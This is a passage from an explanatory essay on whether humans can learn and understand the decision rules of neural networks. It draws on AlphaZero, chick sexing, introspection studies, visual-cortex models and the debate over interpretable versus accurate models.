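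The formula with 42 measurements comes much closer to the best networks. Its advantage over guessing is about three-quarters of that estimated for Poplin's network on single photographs. This suggests that people can name most of what distinguishes men's retinas from women's, but can't judge it accurately by eye or combine so many small differences in their heads.

These comparisons are approximate because the studies used different cameras and people of different ages and ethnic backgrounds. The Kumejima study excluded 555 of its 2,208 normal eyes because the researchers couldn't take the measurements, and those eyes may have been harder to classify. Network performance also varies widely with the amount of training data. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* mentions another network with an AUC of 0.80.

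Even on identical photographs, similar accuracy wouldn't show that people had learned the network's rule. Delavari and colleagues write that their results are consistent with people having learned everything there was to learn from the network. To show this, they would have to measure fidelity by comparing people's answers with the network's, pair by pair. In the quiz, Dieck and colleagues found no significant link between how confidently people and the network classified the same photographs.

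### Looking for new ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible sequences of moves.

Early attempts to learn from AlphaZero mostly looked for ideas that people already had. Sadler and Regan studied its games by hand and noticed habits such as pushing pawns at the edges of the board. In 2022 McGrath and colleagues found that its network represents many concepts that human players use. They examined the network's activations for single positions, not its search or plans.

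*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) searches for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. Co-author Been Kim of Google DeepMind had led the work on TCAV, which can only test for concepts that someone has already thought of.

The new method also represents a concept as a direction in a hidden layer, but it doesn't need a person to supply examples. It writes down conditions that the direction must meet and chooses the simplest direction that meets them:

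minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … such that the conditions hold

Each vᵢ is the weight on one neuron. Suppose the weighted sum must be at least 1 higher in positions that show the concept than in others. If neuron A's activation is 2 higher in those positions and neuron B's is 1 higher, a weight of 0.5 on A is enough, while B alone would need a weight of 1. The method therefore uses A and leaves out B, which keeps irrelevant neurons out of the concept.

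The conditions can apply to one position or to a sequence. Schut and colleagues were mainly interested in sequences, because strong players think in plans, such as moving several pieces from one side of the board to the other. They used AlphaZero's search as well as its network, since both affect which move it plays.

They then filtered the directions for novelty by running AlphaZero's games and human games through the network and comparing the activations. The activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions, even though the human games had more varied board positions. They kept only concepts containing information that was present in the activations from AlphaZero's games and missing from those of human games. This filter can't establish that no person has had the idea. Players might know a plan but avoid it in their games because they think it is bad.

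A second filter tested whether each concept could be taught. The researchers used examples to teach it to another AI system that didn't have it, and kept the concept only if it helped that system choose moves. This removes concepts that are useless for playing chess, but a person might not be able to learn the same thing from the same examples.

### What the grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions. The grandmasters first tried to solve positions without help. They then studied examples that showed AlphaZero's moves and some of the continuations it had calculated, but did not explain the concepts in words. Finally, they tried further positions.

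In one example, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row, where it can help regroup the pieces on the queen's side. According to AlphaZero's calculations, this is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying the examples. Their comments showed that they understood and appreciated its plans. Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional chess principles. They suspect that people form habits early about which ideas matter in which kinds of position, and that AlphaZero never acquired such habits.

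If so, the grandmasters already had most of what they needed and only had to learn when to apply it. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players partly for this reason. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of things a learner can do with help but not alone. By contrast, beginners learned the retinal features just as well as experts did.

The experiment had only four participants and compared their results before and after they studied the examples. They might have improved just by getting used to AlphaZero's style or to the puzzles. In the example above, the natural move is wrong. If many of the puzzles were like this, a player could have improved by learning to distrust the first move that came to mind. A comparison group that studied the same number of AlphaZero's positions, chosen without regard to any concept, would help separate these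 explanations from learning the concepts.

The scoring also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. This makes sense in chess, because AlphaZero is much stronger than the study's participants, and other programs can check its moves. It would be riskier in medicine, where a network's answer may depend on a shortcut that doctors would then learn too.

### Is it understanding if nobody can put it into words?

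The answer depends partly on what the understanding is for. Under de Regt and Dieks's test, people understand a theory if they can see its consequences without an exact calculation. A grandmaster who sees in a new position that the pieces belong on the other side of the board can do something similar, whether or not they can put the rule into words.

But people can also answer correctly from a wrong idea, as some of the best predictors in the experiment by Baer and colleagues seem to have done. Researchers could test for this in chess without asking for a verbal explanation, by changing one detail of a position, such as the square of a single pawn, so that AlphaZero's plan no longer works, and seeing whether the grandmaster notices. Someone who had only memorised the look of the examples would probably still choose the old plan.

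Putting a rule into words has a different advantage, which is that other people can check it. Anyone can measure whether the area around the disc is darker in men, and Delavari and colleagues did so on new photographs before teaching people the rule. A grandmaster who has learned a plan from examples can pass on the examples, but other players can't easily tell whether they have learned the same idea.

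The reporter Grace Huckins discusses this problem in the book *The Prediction Revolution*. MIT Technology Review published an excerpt in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises it. Huckins notes that it is hard to judge how fully the grandmasters understood AlphaZero's ideas. Science also has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues.

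Kim thinks researchers should try to teach people what networks have learned anyway, even if only part of it can be taught. Schut and colleagues argue that a network that diagnoses cancer better than doctors is useful, but that doctors who learned the reasons for its diagnoses could combine them with their own knowledge and apply them to new kinds of cases. Kim also has a personal reason. According to Newsroom America, Kim has young children and wants them to be able to become experts in something, and to have the satisfaction of deep understanding and control over their own lives.

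Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. A physicist who had learned to guess a network's answers from examples, as the grandmasters did, would not meet that standard.

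Krenn suggests that new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. This would help most if a physicist could check the steps leading from each piece to the next. If there were very many pieces, people might still not see why the whole solution works, as with the hundreds of thousands of neurons that a large language model needs to process a single token.

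## Is biological perception any better understood?

Human experts also follow decision rules that nobody wrote down, and many of them can't state those rules. Chick sexing is a well-known example. Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching, but differences such as the comb take about a month to appear. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and decides. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98 per cent of the time.

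Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that sexers often say they have no idea how they decide whether a chick is male or female. One remembered a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Horsey thinks this is ordinary, since most people can't say how they recognise a chair or a tiger either.

### The chick sexers' rule

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to learn an expert's rule for telling male chicks from females. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important spot in each of 18 photographs. They noticed that a bump, which sexers call the bead, bulged in males and was flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed that this was the difference. The researchers then wrote a one-page instruction sheet that took about a minute to read,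 and tested it on students and university staff who had never sexed a chick.

| | Correct on the 18 photographs | Estimate for a normal mix of chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before reading the sheet | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after reading it | 84% | 89.8% |
| Five professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Other novices saw the photographs twice without reading the sheet, and their accuracy fell slightly, from 59 to 54 per cent. The improvement therefore didn't come from practice.

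The novices had not become better than professionals at the real job. The photographs were originally made to show rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can press on the bead to see its shape more clearly. The better evidence is that, after instruction, novices tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as professionals. The correlation between which photographs the two groups found hard rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards. This picture-by-picture comparison is close to a measure of fidelity. The retinal lesson by Delavari and colleagues lacked such a comparison.

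The bead rule is still only a surrogate for what a professional does. The sexers said they reached 95 per cent accuracy in about two and a half months but needed two to six years to reach their best, mostly because they had to learn rare types in which the bead's shape is misleading. Their full rule seems to be a short rule with a long list of exceptions. They already knew part of the short rule, since they said they looked at the bead and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none remembered a teacher showing them a simple diagram.

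### Reasons made up afterwards

When people explain a decision, the explanation may be a guess. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

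In another of their experiments, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Eight such cues raised the average share of students who gave the intended answer, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Students said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand or because they liked the box. Those reasons could be correct for about half of the cued students who gave the intended answer, since 10 per cent gave it without the cue.

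Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer their reasons from general beliefs about what usually causes such choices. They accepted that some people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their experiments didn't show that accurate reports are impossible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that such studies confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the decision rule, because a rule that favours the item on the right depends on position whether or not the chooser could have noticed.

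In experiments on "choice blindness", people explain choices they never made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 87 per cent of the swaps as they happened, and some justified their choice with features found only in the rejected face.

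Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that people often notice the swap and say nothing. Their 41 participants chose between colour photographs on a screen and reported 56 per cent of the swaps immediately. After the researchers explained the trick, participants correctly identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not reported. Participants' pupils had also widened during unreported swaps, which suggests surprise. The evidence was weaker for photographs of faces, where a second group identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported.

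This makes people look less blind to their own choices, but it doesn't make their explanations more reliable. Ten participants in the first experiment never mentioned a swap, and eight of them said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. A listener could not have known that these reasons were invented.

People report what influenced their choices more accurately when they consciously weigh a few known attributes. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the importance people said they gave to each attribute with the importance estimated from their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, which was higher than a group of decision scientists had predicted. But in perception, Nisbett and Wilson point out, it would be absurd to ask someone how much they had relied on converging parallel lines to judge a distance.

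### Edge detectors and the other 85 per cent

To find the rules of perception, scientists therefore have to study the brain as well as ask people how they perceive. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the primary visual cortex of cats, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. They found cells that fired when an edge or bar appeared at a particular angle in a particular place. They called the most straightforward of these cells "simple cells".

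The standard model of a simple cell works just like an artificial neuron that uses max(0, z), with the brightness at each point as its inputs. The weights form a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges:

w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2s²) × cos(2πfx + p)

Here s sets the size of the patch, f sets how fine the stripes are, and p shifts them sideways. Rotating the patch gives a cell that prefers another angle.

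Hubel and Wiesel also found complex cells, which respond to stripes at their preferred angle wherever the stripes fall within the patch. A common model takes the totals from two patches whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, squares them before any negative values are removed, and adds the squares. If the totals are A cos θ and A sin θ, where A depends on the strength of the stripes and θ on their exact position, the sum is A², so the response does not change with position.

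These models are easy to understand, but they leave out a lot. In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that researchers had characterised about 40 per cent of the neurons in this area, partly because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. For those neurons, the models explained about 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in responses. Multiplying the two figures gives 12 to 16 per cent, so about 85 per cent of what the area does was unexplained.

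Predictions have improved much since then. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 29,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice, which were shown up to 65,000 natural images. Their networks needed only two layers to predict over 70 per cent of the variation in responses. They could shrink the second layer without losing accuracy by giving each neuron its own "minimodel", and similar simplifications worked for monkeys. The 70 per cent can't simply replace Olshausen and Field's figure, because it comes from mice and covers only the neurons they recorded.

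Better prediction may also mean less understanding. Chirimuuta argues that the most accurate models of the brain used to be simple enough to understand, but no longer are. For nearly three decades, for example, researchers translated activity in the brain's movement area into the motion of a cursor or robotic arm by assuming that each cell's firing followed the cosine of the intended direction. They now think the assumption is false, but its implications were easy to see. The networks that have replaced such models are more accurate and much harder to interpret.

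### Shrinking a model of the monkey brain

The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley told Michigan Public (2026) that people understand such AI systems about as poorly as they understand their own brains. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, set out to make an accurate model that was also small enough to study. They worked mainly on V4, a middle stage of visual processing in macaque monkeys whose neurons respond to curves, textures and colours. An earlier version of the paper, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), describes the procedure:

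1. Three monkeys looked at a dot while photographs appeared beside it for a tenth of a second each. Electrodes recorded about 50 neurons per session, and the training data eventually covered about 78,000 images.
2. The researchers built a large model to predict how strongly each neuron would fire. It took activations from the middle of ResNet-50, a network trained to recognise objects, and passed them to a group of smaller networks whose predictions it averaged. For some later sessions, the researchers chose images on which the smaller networks disagreed most.
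3. The large model predicted responses to 12 million new photographs. For each V4 neuron, a five-layer network then learned to copy those predictions.
4. They removed the filters that contributed least from each copy and retrained it, repeating this until accuracy had fallen by 5 per cent. A filter is a small pattern of weights that the network applies at every position in the image.

The table shows how much of the variation in a typical neuron's responses each model explained on new images, after correcting for random variation in the recordings.

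| Model | Adjustable numbers | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 activations, the usual approach | about 6 million | 45% |
| Large model | 60 million | 60% |
| Compact model | about 12,000 | 55% |

Like TREPAN, which builds decision trees by querying a network, this method uses a complicated model to label as many new examples as its simpler copy needs. Those labels were essential, since the small five-layer network explained only 11 per cent of the variation when Cowley and colleagues trained it directly on the recordings.

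They then used the compact models to choose images for later sessions with monkeys. Photographs that a model picked out of 500,000 made its neuron fire about 2.4 times as strongly as random photographs did. Images the program created from scratch worked about as well, though the models had predicted they would work better. The researchers also altered photographs so slightly that they looked much the same to people. Alterations meant to excite a neuron raised its response by 84 per cent on average, and those meant to quieten it lowered its response by 33 per cent. This is strong evidence for the models, because most of the countless ways to alter a photograph slightly should make little difference.

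### How the model detects a dot

A typical compact model had 164 filters, few enough to print in one diagram. The models had similar filters in their first three layers. They differed mostly in the next step, which Cowley and colleagues call consolidation, where each model combined many early filters into a few later ones in its own way. A single model that shared 50 filters in each of its first three layers among all the neurons did almost as well as one with many more.

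One compact model responded most strongly to small dots, although it contained no dot-shaped filter. Switching off one particular filter in layer 4 made the model respond equally to dots of every size, but switching off any single filter in layer 3 did not. The researchers then switched off layer 3 filters cumulatively, starting with the least important, and could remove 40 of the 54 before the model's selectivity for small dots began to fail.

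They examined six of the remaining filters. Four respond to the curved edges at the dot's four "corners", and each adds to the total at a nearby position. The other two respond to long edges and subtract from the total. The numbers below are invented to show how this works at the position with the highest total.

| Dot | Added by the corner filters | Subtracted by the edge filters | Total | After replacing negatives with zero |
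|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Small | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Large | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

A tiny dot activates the corner filters only weakly. The four corner signals from a small dot land in the same place and add up, while those from a large dot land in four different places, where the long edges cancel them. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking* suggests that neurons of this kind may help primates notice eyes.

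This is as clear an explanation as researchers have given for almost any part of an image classifier. However, it explains the model and only suggests how the neuron might work. Cowley and colleagues tested the model's predictions on real neurons, but they switched off filters only in the model. To confirm the mechanism, someone would have to trace or disrupt the connections to a dot-detecting neuron in a monkey's brain. The compact models also leave 45 per cent of the variation unexplained, and predicting one neuron is far from explaining how a monkey recognises an object.

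The compression itself seems to work more widely. The 2026 paper reports strong compression of models for two other visual areas, one earlier and one later than V4. In *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, Kamali, Suratgar and colleagues (2025) compressed models that predict brain scans of people watching films, with no significant loss of accuracy. According to Pecchia's *Small Models, Big Insights into Vision*, Cowley's team is now moving from single images to video.

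### Neurons with two preferences

Searching only for the image that most excites a neuron can miss the patterns that reduce its firing. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, studied the primary visual cortex and V4 of macaques. Many neurons there fire at a moderate rate even when the monkey sees a plain grey screen. One kind of pattern makes such a neuron fire faster, and another, equally specific kind makes it slow down or nearly stop firing. Its response changes gradually for images between the two.

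Karantzas and colleagues found these patterns by training networks to imitate 443 neurons in the primary visual cortex and 205 in V4, then showing the networks 1.2 million images. The result depends on the imitations being accurate, and the researchers left out nearly half of the V4 neurons because their imitations weren't accurate enough. They also can't rule out that differences in contrast explain some of the suppression. But they found the same arrangement in mice, and it resembles Cammarata's account of artificial neurons, in which positive and negative activations can have separate functions.

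### Neuroscience's methods on a known machine

The methods of neuroscience are hard to judge on a brain, because nobody knows the correct explanation to check the results against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried them on the MOS 6502, a computer chip used in early Apple, Atari and Commodore machines. The chip has about 3,500 transistors, and engineers know exactly how it works. They simulated every transistor while the chip ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

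First they switched off one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study damage to a brain area. Switching off any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and switching off any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. The chip's transistors carry out small general operations, such as adding binary digits, which the games use in different ways, so it would be wrong to call one of them a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

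Other methods were no better. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a cell's firing varies with the angle of an edge, but these transistors had no special role in producing brightness. A search for the main patterns in the combined activity found signals connected with the chip's clock and with reading and writing memory, but only someone who already knew how the chip worked could recognise them. The results did not reveal the chip's basic organisation into registers, adders and control circuits.

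The comparison is somewhat unfair to neuroscience. A brain can usually lose a single cell without harm, and a whole video game is a very crude choice of behaviour. Jonas and Kording might have found the adding circuits if they had compared programs that add with programs that don't. But they would first have had to suspect that adding was one of the chip's basic operations. Researchers who ablate parts of artificial networks have the same problem.

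### Do networks see as people do?

If networks and people used the same rules, progress on one would help explain the other, but a well-known experiment found a large difference. *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) used pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs chose the shape only 22 per cent of the time and the texture otherwise.

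The difference depends heavily on training. Texture is usually enough to identify objects in ordinary photographs, so networks trained on them had used it as a shortcut. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer helped identify the object, it chose shape 81 per cent of the time. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), a much larger network reached 87 per cent.

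Deep networks predict activity in the visual brain better than older models, but researchers disagree about what this means. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that good predictions on a collection of photographs don't show that a network and a brain use the same features. If every cat in the collection is furry and every car is shiny, a network that uses texture can predict activity in a brain area that uses shape. They recommend instead running controlled experiments that vary one feature at a time. They also say that networks fail to reproduce many findings from psychology.

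Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues provide evidence for this worry in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. They compared nine network designs with brain scans of people looking at 62 images of objects. After training on object recognition and fitting to the scans, all nine predicted activity in a high-level visual area well. If such different designs all succeed, researchers can't tell from that success which one is most like the brain.

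Defenders of the networks reply that no other kind of model can take any photograph and predict both what people will see in it and how their neurons will respond, and that the failures are reasons to build better networks. Cowley and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Their networks predicted responses to specially designed images, which is a much harder test than predicting responses to more of the same photographs. But the network trained only to recognise objects explained less of V4's responses than one trained on the neurons' responses, so learning the task did not by itself produce the brain's solution.

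### Do people ask too much of machines?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People accept a reason in everyday terms from a doctor or judge without asking for a description of the activity of their neurons, and Zerilli and colleagues think a similar kind of explanation should usually be enough for a machine.

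The research on stockings and swapped photographs supports their view of human explanations, at least for quick judgements. It also shows that everyday reasons can be fluent but false, so their proposal to ask machines for the same kind of reasons could produce explanations that satisfy people without being true.

*Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) defends a double standard and describes two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. The texture experiments suggest another argument for this view. People have similar visual systems, so one person can often guess what might mislead another, but few would guess that a network might label a cat-shaped figure an elephant. A network's mistakes can also spread further, since every hospital using a copy will get the same wrong answer for the same image, while mistakes differ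 at least partly between doctors.

Hatcheries checked chick sexers' results instead of relying on explanations of their decisions. In the 1960s, according to Biederman and Shiffrar, one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone less than about 97 per cent accurate would have lost money. This was sensible because a chick's sex was easy to confirm. A doubtful chick could be cut open on the spot, and a wrongly sexed one would soon grow a comb. Checking results would work less well in medicine, where a missed disease may take years to appear and the patients may differ from those in the original tests.

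Networks are also far easier to examine, which is a practical reason to ask more of them. Cowley's team recorded about 50 neurons at a time, out of the many millions in V4, and had to show each image repeatedly because a neuron's response varies from one showing to the next. The electrodes could shift between sessions, so the researchers treated the neurons in each session as new ones. They did not check exactly which layer of the cortex the electrodes had reached, because that would have meant killing the monkeys. With a network that grades retinal photographs, a researcher can record every neuron at once, get exactly the same activations each time the network is given the same photograph, and switch off any part and then restore it.

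## Does an understandable model have to be less accurate?

Developers who want a readable decision rule can build an inherently interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, instead of training a network and explaining it afterwards. Many people expect such a model to be less accurate. Breiman (2001) gave the best-known argument for that view in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*.

Breiman, a statistician who helped invent a standard program for growing decision trees, compared single trees with random forests, which are large collections of trees, each grown with some randomness, that vote on the answer. The forests made fewer errors on all ten datasets in the comparison. In recognising letters, for example, the forest was wrong 3.4 per cent of the time and the single tree 12.4 per cent. But nobody can follow the votes of 100 trees, so Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction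 and an F for interpretability. He gave single trees a B for prediction and an A+ for interpretability. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects this advice for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. For example, COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, but a list of three rules did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

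A short list of factors also leaves fewer chances for data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could follow it if its owners published it. The comparison therefore shows that 130 factors did no better than a few, but it is weak evidence about neural networks.

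### Many models that are almost equally good

Rudin's general argument builds on something Breiman had noticed. Suppose an analyst wants to predict an outcome from five of 30 available measurements. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting formulas usually have errors within 1 per cent of the best. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as:

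{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here L(f) is the loss, or error, of model f on the training data, f* is the best model in the class, and θ is a margin the analyst chooses. If many different models fall within the margin, at least one is likely to be simple.

Noise in the data makes it more likely that a simple model will be about as accurate as a complex one. Suppose the true answer is yes when two whole numbers from 0 to 4 differ by at least 2, as in the two-input network, but each recorded answer has a probability q of being wrong. A rule list that matches the true answers on a share m of inputs then matches the recorded answers with probability q + m(1 − 2q). Suppose also that each rule can only give a yes, by comparing single inputs with fixed values, and that every case not covered by a rule is a no. Matching all the true answers then takes six rules, but the best two rules match 84 per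 cent of them.

| Answers recorded wrongly | Six rules | Two rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84% | 16 points |
| 20% | 80% | 70.4% | 9.6 points |
| 40% | 60% | 56.8% | 3.2 points |

With a margin of 5 points, the two-rule list is in the Rashomon set only in the last row. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a further effect that comes from how analysts work. Noise makes complex models more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Analysts who notice this switch to simpler models, and a larger share of those are close to the best.

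Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, add a geometric argument. They treat each model as a point, with the distance between two points measuring how differently the models behave. They assume that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. A Rashomon set with room for four non-overlapping balls of radius δ must then contain at least four simple models, one in each ball.

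The argument depends heavily on this assumption. It is reasonable for a table of medical measurements, where a short tree can often come close to a complicated one. It fails for photographs if the only simple models are short trees that test single pixels. The Rashomon set may also be small when the data contain little noise. Rudin (2025) accepts this limit in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* and gives images as an example, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair.

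Breiman's own results fit this account fairly well. Even the forest was wrong 24.2 per cent of the time in predicting diabetes, and the single tree was only 1.1 points worse, compared with 9 points for letters. But the tree was 8.4 points worse at identifying types of glass, where the forest's error rate was also high. Rudin adds that Breiman's tree program, which dates from 1984, chose one question at a time, whereas newer programs can search for the best tree as a whole.

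### Tables of measurements

Rudin and colleagues tested this by predicting who would fail to repay a loan, using credit histories that the scoring company FICO had released for a competition in explaining black-box models. Boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, were 72.3 per cent accurate, and an eight-layer neural network was 72.2 per cent accurate. A single optimised tree with seven end points reached about 72 per cent.

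An additive model did slightly better, at 73.8 per cent. It scores each input separately and adds up the scores. Unlike in a linear model, a score can follow a curve, so risk can fall with age and then level off. These differences are too small to rank the models, because each model's accuracy varied by about two points between test samples.

A scoring system is simpler still, since it uses only small whole numbers that a person can add in their head. In one of Rudin's examples, a computer-generated scale adds one point for each of four facts, such as being 18 to 24 on release from prison, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. A total of −1 means an 11.9 per cent risk of another arrest, and a total of 4 means 95.3 per cent.

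Equally accurate models can give different reasons for their answers. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input to their credit models, an outside agency's risk estimate, loss rose by 18 per cent for the boosted trees and 1 per cent for the additive model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, the set of models that are about equally accurate. It proposes fixing a library of concepts before training, so that every training run produces a model whose outputs break down into the same concepts.

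Recent neural networks have made the comparison less favourable to simple models. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. It then predicts by reading the whole training table along with the new case, without changing its weights. According to *TabTune* (2025), these models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets, against 0.828 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the model also beat carefully tuned boosted trees on its makers' collection of business and medical tables.

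Loan default was one of Rudin's main examples, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers better than the boosted-tree program CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets. Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks can't make meaningful progress on noisy problems like these now looks too strong. But the gains are small, and these figures don't directly compare the new networks with an optimised tree or additive model.

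*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared simple and complex models on two well-known datasets. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and whether a customer would leave a bank.

| Model | Income | Bank customers |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 86.9% | 86.1% |
| Random forest | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| Ordinary neural network | 85.0% | 86.0% |
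| XNNTab | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| Decision tree | 85.1% | 84.9% |
| Logistic regression | 81.5% | 80.8% |

The decision tree scored between one and two points below the best model. Logistic regression, which bases its answer on a weighted sum of the inputs, scored more than five points below it. XNNTab, Elhadri and colleagues' own design, is a neural network containing a sparse autoencoder. It adds up 64 learned features, each described by a short rule about the inputs. They call it fully interpretable, but about 30 features are active for a typical person in the income data, and each rule they list for that dataset covers only 24 to 82 per cent of the training examples that strongly activate its feature.

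Networks with readable parts don't always predict better than a simple model. In *BIRDNet*, Dash (2026) built networks in which each neuron in the first hidden layer represents a rule about two genes or proteins, such as "if this one is high, that one is high". These networks ranked cases almost as well as ordinary networks, but their accuracy was up to 6.5 points lower. A version of logistic regression that ignores most inputs ranked cases as well as the rule-based networks, or better, on five of six datasets. Networks with randomly chosen pairs did no worse than those with real rules, so although the rules made the networks easier to read, they didn't improve the predictions.

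On tabular data, a carefully built simple model is usually at most a few points less accurate than a more complex one, and sometimes just as accurate. The short medical rules from NeuroRule are consistent with this.

### Prototypes and named concepts in images

With images, designers usually keep a deep network to process the pixels and make only its last steps readable. One such design, the prototype network, compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures:

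1. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a grid of descriptions, one for each small region.
2. The prototype network compares every region with a set of stored prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow from a training photograph.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity score of the best-matching region.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the answer.

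The explanation "this part looks like that part" is therefore a step in the calculation rather than a story added later. Chen, Li and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2019, reported that it lowered accuracy in identifying birds by at most 3.5 percentage points. But a deep network still calculates the similarity scores, and it may treat two regions as similar for reasons that people can't see. In the *HIVE* experiments, people who saw such comparisons often believed wrong answers.

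Explaining the decision on each picture also does not produce a short account of the whole rule. Parise and Mac Namee (2025), in *Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations*, converted a prototype network for ten bird species into 71 rules about which prototypes are present or absent. The rules matched the network's answer on only 70.4 per cent of test images and were 71.6 per cent accurate, compared with 85.1 per cent for the network.

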